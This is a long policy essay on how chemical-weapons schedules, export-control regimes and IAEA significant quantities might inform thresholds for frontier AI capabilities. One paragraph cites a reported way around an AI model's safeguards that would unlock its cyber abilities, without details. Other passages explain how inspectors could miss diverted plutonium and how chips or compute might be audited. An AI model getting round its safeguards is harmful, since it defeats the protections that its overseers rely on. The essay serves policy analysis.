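Changes to the schedules follow a simplified procedure that negotiators designed for technical and administrative matters. Any member can submit a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to assess its consequences. The Executive Council, a smaller group of members, must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the council recommends it, the proposal succeeds unless a member objects within another 90 days. An objection sends it to the next conference of all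 members, which seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority. A successful change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

One state can therefore delay a change but cannot veto it. The change binds every member, including any that objected, and needs no international ratification. If no state objects, the process should take about a year.

### Adding Novichok agents

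Members did not use this procedure to add a chemical until Novichok agents, nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, appeared in Britain. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but did not try to list them, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and alerting other states to a new type of weapon. Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet chemist, later published the agents' structures in a book, but the OPCW's scientific advisers could not confirm them.

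On 4 March 2018, a Novichok agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. On 30 June, Dawn Sturgess was exposed to the agent from a discarded perfume bottle in nearby Amesbury and later died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

In April 2018, Guatemala raised the idea of amending the schedules, according to Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022). Russia asked the OPCW's staff to draft a change, but only a member can formally propose one. More than seven months passed between the Salisbury attack and the first formal proposal. The dates below come mainly from the decisions reproduced in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023).

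| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of Novichok agents |
| 29 November 2018 | Russia submits a rival proposal in five parts |
| 14 January 2019 | The council recommends the joint proposal, and Russia dissociates itself from the consensus |
| 25 February 2019 | The council rejects the Russian proposal |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the joint proposal, and Burundi objects to the rejection of Russia's |
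| September 2019 | Russia submits a revised proposal without the fifth part |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference of members adopts both proposals by consensus |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes enter into force |

Two parts of Russia's proposal overlapped with the joint one, and a third added a single Novichok agent. The fourth covered carbamates, an unrelated group of nerve agents that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never turned into weapons. OPCW staff found that the chemicals in the fifth part did not meet the Schedule 1 criteria, and Russia dropped that part once it was clear that other members would not accept it. The joint proposal's sponsors refused to merge the two texts, so the conference adopted both with one stroke of the gavel, which meant neither side had to let the other's proposal pass first.

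The written criteria gave members a technical reason to reject one part of Russia's proposal without rejecting all of it. The bargain was also political, since each side got the list to include chemicals linked to the other's past research.

The process took 600 days from the first proposal to entry into force, about eight months longer than it would have taken without an objection. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set out what members then had to declare. Australia had changed its regulations by the June date of entry into force, but the Canada Treaty Series gives 5 February 2021 as the date for Canada.

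Costanzi and Koblentz point out two gaps in the amendment. It covers only one member of one Novichok family and omits another family entirely, so a weapons programme could develop close relatives of the listed agents. It also does not require states to declare facilities they had already dismantled. Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the Shikhany site, where former Soviet scientists say Novichoks originated.

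### How well the comparison with AI holds

A chemical is much easier to identify than an AI capability. After the Salisbury attack, several laboratories independently analysed samples and confirmed the identity of the chemical that Britain had reported. The molecule has the same structure in every laboratory. Officials can identify a model's files just as exactly, but they need to know what the model can do, which changes with its tools, its token budget and any further training.

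Chemists can also list substances that nobody has made. The entries in the joint proposal describe a common core with attached groups of up to ten carbon atoms, so each entry covers a huge number of related molecules. AI researchers have no comparable way to identify a dangerous ability from a model's design. A list of named models would be out of date within months, and a list of capabilities would require testers to keep revising their tests.

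Amending a list this way would also be too slow for AI. If an amendment took 600 days, or even the year that an uncontested chemical amendment can take, developers would release several generations of models before the list changed.

The Novichok amendment also placed very little burden on industry. Australia's regulator, ASNO, found no past or current interest in making or using the chemicals there, according to its *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*. A frontier model that can break into computers, however, can also help defenders find flaws, and companies earn money from its coding and research skills. In that respect it is closer to a Schedule 3 chemical, which factories may make in bulk if they report it, than to a nerve agent.

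These differences are serious, but the convention does not depend on a complete list. Using a Novichok agent as a weapon was already illegal in 2018, before any schedule listed it. Kelle reports that in August 2020, soon after the amendment, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself listed. The general purpose criterion still banned its use as a weapon, although its absence from the schedules weakened declarations and inspections.

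Governments could use the same structure for AI. A general rule might require safeguards for any model that significantly helps people make biological weapons. A separate list would name the tests whose results developers must report. If a model scored below the threshold on every listed test, but a red team found that it could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the general rule would still apply. Governments could update the list often without renegotiating the rule.

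The chemical rule would need one major change to work for AI, because it depends on intent. Almost every developer of a general-purpose model intends lawful uses, so nearly all of them would pass a test of purpose. A loss of control could also happen without anyone intending it. An AI rule would have to depend on what a model could foreseeably do, which again raises the problem of measuring capabilities. The condition on types and quantities is easier to adapt. If a company said a powerful cyber model was only for defenders but sold it to anyone who paid, regulators could treat the sales as inconsistent with the stated purpose.

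Governments could put a general rule and a graded list into a summit declaration, but it would not legally bind them as the convention binds its members, who must declare listed chemicals, admit inspectors and accept amendments they opposed. Even legal duties do not guarantee honesty. The OPCW confirmed the agent used in Salisbury from samples taken after the attack, 25 years after the convention opened for signature, and no member had declared it.

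## How do export control groups agree on lists without a treaty?

The chemical schedules are backed by a binding treaty, but four groups of governments keep export control lists based only on political understandings. The lists define items by their technical features. Each member tells the others that it will require a licence to export the listed items, then writes that requirement into its own law. Exporters who break that law can go to prison, but the groups have no treaties of their own that oblige governments to follow the lists. These groups are the closest precedent for a non-binding AI threshold because their members have agreed on exact numbers and how to measure them.

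| Group | Origin | Members | What it lists | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Suppliers' response to India's 1974 nuclear test | 48 | Nuclear material, equipment and related civilian goods | Member since 2004 | Member |
| Australia Group | 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran | 42 countries and the EU | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | Outside | Outside |
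| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987, among the G7 | 35 | Missiles, drones and their parts | Outside; applied in 2004 | Member |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Agreed in December 1995 | 42 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses | Outside | Member |

Wassenaar replaced COCOM, the committee through which 17 Western-aligned states had restricted exports to the communist bloc, as NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* recounts. COCOM members could veto each other's sales, but Wassenaar members gave up that power and kept only the common list.

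### From a proposal to national law

In the Wassenaar Arrangement, a member that wants a new entry sends a written proposal to a group of technical experts, who argue over the wording at several meetings a year. Members have agreed that the experts should consider whether buyers could get the item from countries outside the group, whether governments could control its export effectively, and whether anyone can write a "clear and objective specification" of it. Many of the AI capabilities that governments worry about would not meet that last criterion today.

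Wording that the experts accept goes to a plenary of all members, which normally meets each December. The plenary decides by consensus, so one objection can block an entry. The members published their latest lists on 5 December 2025, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025). Their experts also stay in informal contact with the missile and nuclear groups about list questions, according to a statement by the chair published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

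Each country then has to put the agreed entry into law. Helder explains in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* that the European Commission does this for the EU by amending an annex to the dual-use regulation, and that this annex covers the decisions of all four groups. In the United States, the Commerce Department revises its control list. This step can take months or, as with intrusion software, many years.

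Each member decides for itself whether to grant a licence, so two governments can agree exactly on what a controlled machine is, yet one may approve a sale that the other would refuse. On the four levels of agreement used for AI, the groups fully reach the third but only partly reach the fourth, because they agree that someone must review the sale but not on what the review should decide.

### The missile line of 300 km and 500 kg

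France, West Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States began talks on missile exports in 1983, and Canada and Japan joined later. NTI reports that the seven reached an interim agreement in 1985 and announced the Missile Technology Control Regime on 16 April 1987. They defined a nuclear-capable missile as one that could carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The weight was roughly that of a simple, early nuclear warhead, and the distance was about the shortest that would matter strategically in a compact region.

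Complete systems above both figures fall into Category I, and members apply a strong presumption against selling them. Category II covers a wider range of parts, materials and smaller systems, which members may sell more freely. According to the MTCR, members review all transfers of listed items case by case.

The Category I threshold applies to what a missile can do, whatever the seller advertises. Suppose a company offers a rocket that carries 600 kg for 280 km. That range is below the threshold, but with 100 kg less on board the rocket might fly 310 km, which would put it in Category I. Under the annex, governments must account for this trade-off. They must also calculate the maximum range with full fuel tanks and ignore operational restrictions, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the category by programming the missile to stop early. The Seoul ministers took a similar approach to AI when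 they asked how severe the risk would be "absent appropriate mitigations".

The numbers have not changed in almost forty years, but they now match the danger less well. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* reports that in 1993 members extended the regime to missiles intended to deliver chemical and biological weapons, because those weapons can weigh far less than 500 kg. For these missiles, the intended use matters more than the payload. Large surveillance drones later exceeded the thresholds too, although a slow drone is easier to shoot down than a ballistic missile. The United States proposed a change but could not get consensus. In 2020 it announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 km an hour as if they were in the lower category. The written definition did not change, but the United States, the largest exporter, no longer applied it as the other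 members had agreed.

### Computer performance

Missile designers still face much the same physics as in 1987, but computers improve every year. COCOM and then Wassenaar controlled fast computers because governments used them to design nuclear weapons and break codes. Both groups measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary products soon exceeded any fixed limit. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer as a supercomputer because it exceeded an American export limit.

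The United States responded by raising the limit repeatedly. For sales to countries such as China and Russia, the speed above which exporters generally needed a licence rose from 28,000 in August 2000 to 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. However, a buyer could still link many uncontrolled machines into one powerful system.

In December 2005 Wassenaar members replaced the measure itself with adjusted peak performance, which is the number of 64-bit additions and multiplications a computer can do each second, multiplied by a weight for the type of processor. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which work on many numbers at once and suit scientific calculation, and 0.3 for others. A machine with 100 processors, each doing four operations per cycle at 2.5 billion cycles a second, has a raw speed of one trillion operations a second. It scores 0.3 with ordinary processors,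 which is below the first limit of 0.75, and 0.9 with vector processors, which is above it. By 2021 members had raised the limit to 70, more than ninety times the original figure.

This measure missed AI chips, which mostly do calculations of 16 bits or fewer. In October 2022 the United States introduced its own measure, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each, and combined it with a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with others. Nvidia then sold China a version of its leading chip with connections slow enough to stay under that limit. A year later the Commerce Department replaced the limit on connection speed with one on performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area.

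The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gives the thresholds for the strictest class of chips. A chip falls into that class if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if its performance is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A chip with a performance of 4,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 5, so it stays out of the class. If its area were 600 square millimetres, its density would be about 6.7 and it would be included.

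Compute thresholds for AI models have both weaknesses these revisions were meant to fix. The history of computer controls suggests that governments can tolerate an outdated figure if they agree in advance to revise it often. An unsuitable measure is harder to manage, because companies can design products around it faster than a group of 42 states can replace it.

### The dispute over intrusion software

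In December 2013 Wassenaar members tried to define a dangerous kind of software by its function. European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, and Britain proposed an entry to control those sales.

The members defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. It also had to extract or change data, or alter the normal path of a program so that the program would run instructions from outside. The members exempted some common tools, such as debuggers, which programmers use to find errors.

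The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. If they had covered the software, a dissident with spyware on her phone would have needed a licence to cross a border. In export law, technology includes technical information, so sending that information by email can count as an export.

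Security researchers objected that this wording described their daily work. They often prove that a flaw is serious by writing an exploit, which gets past protections and makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. If a researcher in Berlin finds a flaw in an American browser and sends the company a detailed explanation of how to exploit it, she is helping to fix the flaw but also exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Companies that test their clients' defences by attacking them had the same problem with their tools, as did teams that shared samples across borders during an attack.

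The EU put the definition into law at the end of 2014. In May 2015 the United States published a draft rule that was stricter than the international text in some respects, including a presumption against licences for products that used zero-days. The draft drew hundreds of comments. Google told the Commerce Department that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. That year HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where contestants demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can repair them, because it was unsure of the rules for taking exploits across borders.

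The Commerce Department shelved the draft within months, and in early 2016 the US government decided to renegotiate the definition. The government added security researchers to its delegation. The first attempt, at the December 2016 plenary, achieved little. In December 2017 members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also narrowed the software entry from tools that operate or communicate with intrusion software to tools for its "command and control", which excluded much ordinary security software. The United States published its own rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

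The revision kept the basic definition of intrusion software. Members could not find a function that only attackers use, so they exempted defensive exchanges based on their purpose and recipient. This is similar to the general purpose criterion for chemicals. A definition of dangerous cyber capability in AI would face the same difficulty, since a filter that stops a model from writing exploits also stops it from helping defenders.

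AI thresholds have one advantage here, because a developer can restrict a model's strongest cyber functions to vetted defenders. Officials would do well to consult defenders before writing the conditions for access, since the main objections to the 2013 text came from people whose work the negotiators had not understood.

Even a good definition might not have stopped spyware sales. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a general export licence in 2015 and revoked it only in 2016, although the company's products were on the EU's control list the whole time.

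### Small memberships and the consensus rule

China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where it has opposed India's admission since 2016. It applied to join the missile regime in 2004, but the members never admitted it. China has long criticised such groups as clubs that deny technology to developing countries, and in 2021 it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on the right to peaceful uses of technology. It has still copied some of their work, and the missile export list it issued in 2002 closely resembles the missile regime's annex.

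The Chinese list shows that a state can adopt a definition it had no part in writing. But the other governments have no say in how China interprets the text or whether it grants a licence. This would be a serious gap for AI because China's developers are strong.

Wassenaar decides by unanimity, so Russia, as a member, can block its decisions. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, members could no longer agree on several proposed entries for new technology. WorldECR (2024), a publication on trade controls, reported that American and European officials had discussed excluding Russia or continuing without it, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". It cited an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that also attributed slow decisions to the unanimity rule and to holding only one plenary a year. Russia has also obstructed new admissions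 even when candidates met the conditions, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

Like-minded governments responded by putting the blocked entries into their national laws without a group decision. The clearest example is quantum computing, where Britain, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States all adopted controls that start at 34 working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, combined with limits on error rates. They published no scientific case for choosing 34. The identical wording almost certainly came from earlier confidential talks, so these governments were using technical work that the plenary had never adopted.

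The United States also gave other countries a reason to adopt the same controls. In September 2024 it restricted exports of such items but let exporters ship them without a licence to countries that had introduced equivalent controls. Companies in countries that copied the definitions therefore kept easy access to American technology. Governments could use a similar incentive for AI thresholds, for instance by giving countries that test in the same way quicker access to restricted models.

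In September 2025 the European Commission added items that Russia had blocked to the EU list. This was the first time since the invasion of Ukraine that the Commission had acted without international consensus, according to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, which cites the Financial Times. The Commission argued that common EU controls were clearer and fairer to companies than separate national ones. Helder says the update reflects the four groups' "decisions and commitments", which could include entries that most members supported but Russia blocked.

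SIPRI reports that all four export control groups made small updates to their lists in 2025, while a growing number of states adopted controls outside Wassenaar. South Korea took over as chair of the Wassenaar plenary for 2026. Russia is still a member, and decisions still require consensus. Members therefore maintain old entries together, while willing members add controls on contested new technology by copying each other's laws. Copying is faster, but countries that don't take part can sell what the others restrict, and small differences between national texts can grow because nobody is responsible for removing them.

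### The American control on model weights

The United States tried to apply export controls directly to AI models in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It acted alone instead of first proposing an entry to Wassenaar. The new US entry, 4E091, covered closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sending those weights to any other country required a licence. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that officials considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

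The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule by citing dangers similar to those discussed at the summits: help for non-experts with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and military and intelligence uses. But the rule did not require exporters to test models for any of these. It protected against theft and diversion because, the Bureau reasoned, anyone who stole a model's weights could copy them and instantly send them anywhere.

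Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could use an exception to the licence requirement if they met security conditions. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces the conditions for storing weights abroad. Operators had to keep the weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast information could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers produced in data centres with controlled American chips.

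The rule did not apply to weights that a developer had published. It also exempted a closed model above 10²⁶ operations if it was less capable than the best open-weight model, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The threshold thus rose with the capability of the best model anyone could download. Wassenaar experts similarly consider whether buyers can get an item elsewhere. This approach avoided pointless licences, but a dangerous open release would also loosen the control on closed models.

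Exporters never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American allies. A planned replacement went to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, and the Commerce Department withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

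On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reporting that another company had warned officials of a way around the safeguards that would unlock the models' full cyber abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

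Unlike the 2025 rule, the letter set no numerical threshold and restricted the use of American models over the internet by people abroad. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated access to a model as an export, and three of its advisory opinions had treated remote use of software differently. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Other developers could not tell from the letter which model features would bring them a similar order.

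The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the successor to the 2025 rule, which concerns chips, on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinds the old regulations, and Morrison Foerster confirms that this removes the entry for model weights. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or 2,500 chips at the 4,800 line. Officials can calculate that figure from the number and type of chips, without testing a model.

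American export law now has no general definition of an AI model that needs a licence. Mayer Brown suggests the department could publish one in a temporary category of its control list once it has identified the technical features that concern it. Other governments could then copy the entry, as they copied the 34-qubit line. The entry would still not restrict published weights, because developers lose control of them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

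## How did nuclear inspectors settle on measurable quantities?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks what happens to nuclear material inside countries. Its inspectors plan their work around exact figures, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The negotiators who wrote the inspection rules left those figures out. Technical advisers supplied them six years later, as guidelines rather than legal limits.

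### What safeguards verify

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in March 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. Each state signs a binding agreement with the IAEA, which calls its inspections, measurements and record checks "safeguards". In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, 182 of which had comprehensive agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

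The model for these agreements, known as INFCIRC/153, gives their objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or unknown purposes. Inspectors cannot physically stop a government from taking its own plutonium, but a state that expects the IAEA to catch it early may decide not to try. The IAEA acknowledges that it cannot give absolute assurance that no material has been diverted.

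"Timely" and "significant" are as vague as the Seoul ministers' "meaningfully". A delegate could agree to both words without knowing whether inspectors would visit every week or every year.

### The committee of 1970–71

The IAEA's Board of Governors set up a committee in April 1970 to draft the model agreement. The agency had only 180 days from the NPT's entry into force to start negotiating with the treaty's first members. *Telegram 1930 From the Embassy in Austria to the Department of State* (US Department of State, 1970) describes how American diplomats won Soviet support for the plan, with two reservations, through talks before and during the Board's meeting. Spain, with help from India, wanted the committee to revise the agency's whole safeguards system. The United States, Britain and Italy kept the task narrow by drafting a statement that put off the wider questions until the NPT work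 was done.

Nearly 50 states took part in 82 meetings between June 1970 and March 1971, under successive chairmen from Austria, Ghana and Hungary. *Ready for negotiation* (IAEA Bulletin, 1971) reports that the states settled every difficult point by consensus, without a vote.

The delegates wanted different things. Ungerer, who represented West Germany in Vienna, recalled in *Safeguards* (1971) that states with little nuclear industry wanted a quick result. Several industrial states had signed the NPT but would not ratify it until they had seen acceptable safeguards. Countries outside the treaty mostly wanted to avoid paying for it. Peter Kelly, a British delegate, wrote in the same set of articles that delegates increasingly moved their disputes from the boardroom to the lounge and nearby restaurants.

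The industrial states got firm limits on intrusion. Inspectors would normally visit only agreed "strategic points" in a plant, and the IAEA would protect commercial secrets. Each state would keep its own accounts of nuclear material, which the agency would check with independent measurements. The committee also capped routine inspection for each class of plant, in days or years of an inspector's time, before anyone had quantified the danger.

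Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company wrote that delegates who reached consensus did not always share the same understanding of what they had agreed. He blamed this partly on a lack of time and partly on the nature of large negotiations. Much of the detail went into later arrangements with individual states.

### From words to kilograms

The IAEA asked its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a body of technical experts, to define the key terms. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group spent several years on the task. It decided to put numbers on the quantity of material, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The group submitted its estimates in 1977 and described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and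 the agency accepted them on that basis.

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The amount allows for losses during manufacturing. The table combines the current quantities and conversion times with the detection goals from the 2001 edition. Conversion times are estimates of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

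| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | One month |
| High-enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | One month |
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
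| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The uranium figures count only uranium-235, the isotope that matters most for a bomb, so a power company would need 1,500 kg of fuel enriched to 5 per cent to hold one significant quantity.

In setting conversion times, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested the processes and made the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. Inspectors therefore don't have to judge a government's intentions before deciding how often to visit. In the 2001 edition, the agency allowed longer detection goals for states where it had found no sign of undeclared activity, and it now writes a separate inspection plan for many states.

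OpenAI used a similar standard in August 2026 when it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level. Both standards call for precautions before anyone has proved the danger.

### Balancing a plant's books

Inspectors check a plant's accounts much as an auditor checks a warehouse. They take the opening stock, add receipts, and subtract shipments and the closing stock. Anything left over is called "material unaccounted for".

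The example below uses invented figures for two reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. Their sizes roughly match Cochran's description of a pilot plant and a large commercial one. The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1 per cent, expressed as a standard deviation, when this kind of plant balances its plutonium accounts. The table applies that percentage to the plutonium each plant receives in a year.

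| Plutonium over one year | Small plant | Large plant |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 50 kg | 500 kg |
| Plus receipts | 800 kg | 8,000 kg |
| Minus shipments | 790 kg | 7,900 kg |
| Minus closing stock | 55 kg | 550 kg |
| Unaccounted for | 5 kg | 50 kg |
| Expected measurement error | 8 kg | 80 kg |

More than six significant quantities are unaccounted for at the large plant, but this gap is smaller than the expected error. An honest operator could easily report the same figures, since some plutonium sticks to pipes and every instrument is slightly off.

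Suppose inspectors raise an alarm when the gap exceeds twice the expected error, and the errors follow a normal distribution. If nobody had taken anything, they would still raise an alarm about 2 per cent of the time. If a state took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 16 per cent at the small plant and about 3 per cent at the large one. A state would have to take 160 kg, or 20 significant quantities, from the large plant to face an even chance of an alarm. Cochran similarly estimated that a state could take a significant quantity from a large plant in about a month without detection.

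Balancing the accounts every month helps, because each balance covers less material and so has less error. But a state could take the 8 kg in small amounts over the year, and repeated measurements will not correct the error of an instrument that always reads slightly low. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras, seals and other monitoring, which the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back* describes as important complements to accounting.

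Reactors are much easier to check. Their fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can count, so the expected gap is zero and any discrepancy needs an explanation.

Even perfect accounts cover only the material that a state has declared. In the 1990s the IAEA strengthened safeguards after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states with comprehensive agreements. That led in 1997 to a model for an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. By 2024, 137 of the states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force. The agency could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of those states, but for another 61 it could conclude this only about declared material.

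### Are the quantities too high?

Critics have long argued that a state could build a bomb with much less than a significant quantity. Cochran and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed cutting the figures for plutonium and high-enriched uranium about eightfold, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg. According to Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025), the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

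The IAEA presents its figures as approximate planning values that include manufacturing losses. Moore adds that people often mistake them for the minimum needed for a bomb. That is a fair defence of using a round number to schedule inspections, but it does not fully answer the critics. The agency's own definition is based on the amount at which a bomb becomes possible, which is no more than 4 kg if a skilled state could make one from that much.

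Moore attributes the figures' survival mainly to money. Halving the plutonium quantity would require the agency, which he describes as chronically underfunded, to inspect about twice as often. Member states would have to pay for and tolerate the extra visits, so a technical correction becomes a political dispute. A lower figure would also make the accounting problem look worse. The large plant's error of 80 kg equals ten significant quantities today but would equal 80 if the quantity were 1 kg.

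The detection goals have drawn criticism too. Cochran pointed out that a goal of one month is longer than the 7 to 10 days a state might need to convert plutonium metal. He thought even a month would be too short for diplomats to respond, and the agency inspected less often than its goals required. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) found a wide range of views among experts on how to define timeliness and how much of it safeguards needed.

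The 1977 figures were provisional, but the IAEA gave the same significant quantities in 2001 and 2022. Although guidelines should be easier to change than a treaty, a number is hard to change once an agency has built its budget, staffing and agreements around it. AI negotiators would therefore do better to set a review date at the start than to rely on the word "provisional".

A number chosen for one purpose may not suit another. UNIDIR's *Addressing Disparities in a Non-Discriminatory Fissile Material Treaty* (2023) lists the meaning of "significant quantity" as one difficulty for a proposed treaty on material for nuclear weapons, because some members would hold large stocks outside safeguards. A missing 8 kg of plutonium could give one country its first bomb but would hardly change the position of a country with thousands of bombs.

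The IAEA has sometimes extended its monitoring without placing a new legal duty on states. Neptunium and americium could fuel an explosive device, but the agency's statute does not include them in the nuclear material it safeguards. In 1999 the agency's Board arranged for states to report on them through voluntary exchanges of letters. The Board judged that they posed a much lower risk than the materials already under safeguards, which probably made a voluntary arrangement easier to accept.

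### What could an "IAEA for AI" count?

In 2023 several academics, companies and public figures, including the UN Secretary-General, called for an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one version in detail. Its International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether developers followed them and help more countries benefit from AI. A separate agreement would allow exports of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.

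Critics said that states did not agree about the danger, and Belfield replied that government tests would supply evidence. Tests have since supplied it for cyberattack, though governments still have no common threshold. Critics also objected that software is intangible, and he answered that training a frontier model takes expensive chips, huge data centres and a lot of electricity. He rejected the claim that the IAEA had failed, because most assessments credit it with building consensus on safeguards and detecting violations.

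#### Chips

Chips are the best candidate for counting because they are separate objects, like fuel assemblies, so an accurate register should leave none unaccounted for. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity, recording every transfer and auditing owners at random. Only a few companies make these chips, and he suggests a register could begin with reports from six firms.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. The IAEA calculates the number of items to check as *n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)), where *N* is the number of items, *D* is the smallest number of missing items that would matter and *β* is the acceptable chance of failing to detect that loss. Suppose a data centre has declared 100,000 chips and 2,500 missing chips would matter, which is the number at which the American rule of November 2026 begins to require a licence for the strictest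 class. If that many were missing, a random sample of only 93 chips would give inspectors a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

But a chip is equipment, so it is closer to a centrifuge than to plutonium. The same chips can run a customer service system or train a model that writes cyberattacks. There is also no obvious significant quantity of chips, because fewer chips can do the same computation by running longer. In principle, 2,500 chips running for a year can do as much as 25,000 running for about five weeks.

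#### Computation

Measuring computation can help auditors detect unreported training while it is under way. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to answer promptly may be busy with unreported training. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is being used for, which protects commercial secrets better than a visit would.

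The difficulty, as with compute thresholds, is that better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability, whereas plutonium's physical properties have not changed since 1977. If the computation needed halved every year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, far below a threshold set at today's level. Belfield concedes that major gains in algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken his case.

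#### Test results

Test results are the closest measure of the capabilities governments fear, but they cannot go into a material balance. That calculation works because plutonium does not multiply in storage or disappear when someone moves it. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing appears to be missing. The copy can be used immediately, while the IAEA's detection goals are based on a state needing days or months to convert the material it has taken. New tools can also make a model more capable after a test without adding any material for an inspector to measure.

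AI institutes could still borrow the IAEA's statistical approach when they set pass marks, and would not need a treaty to start. Before it runs a test, the agency chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, often about 1 per cent, and a target probability of detecting a real problem.

### Safeguards through summits

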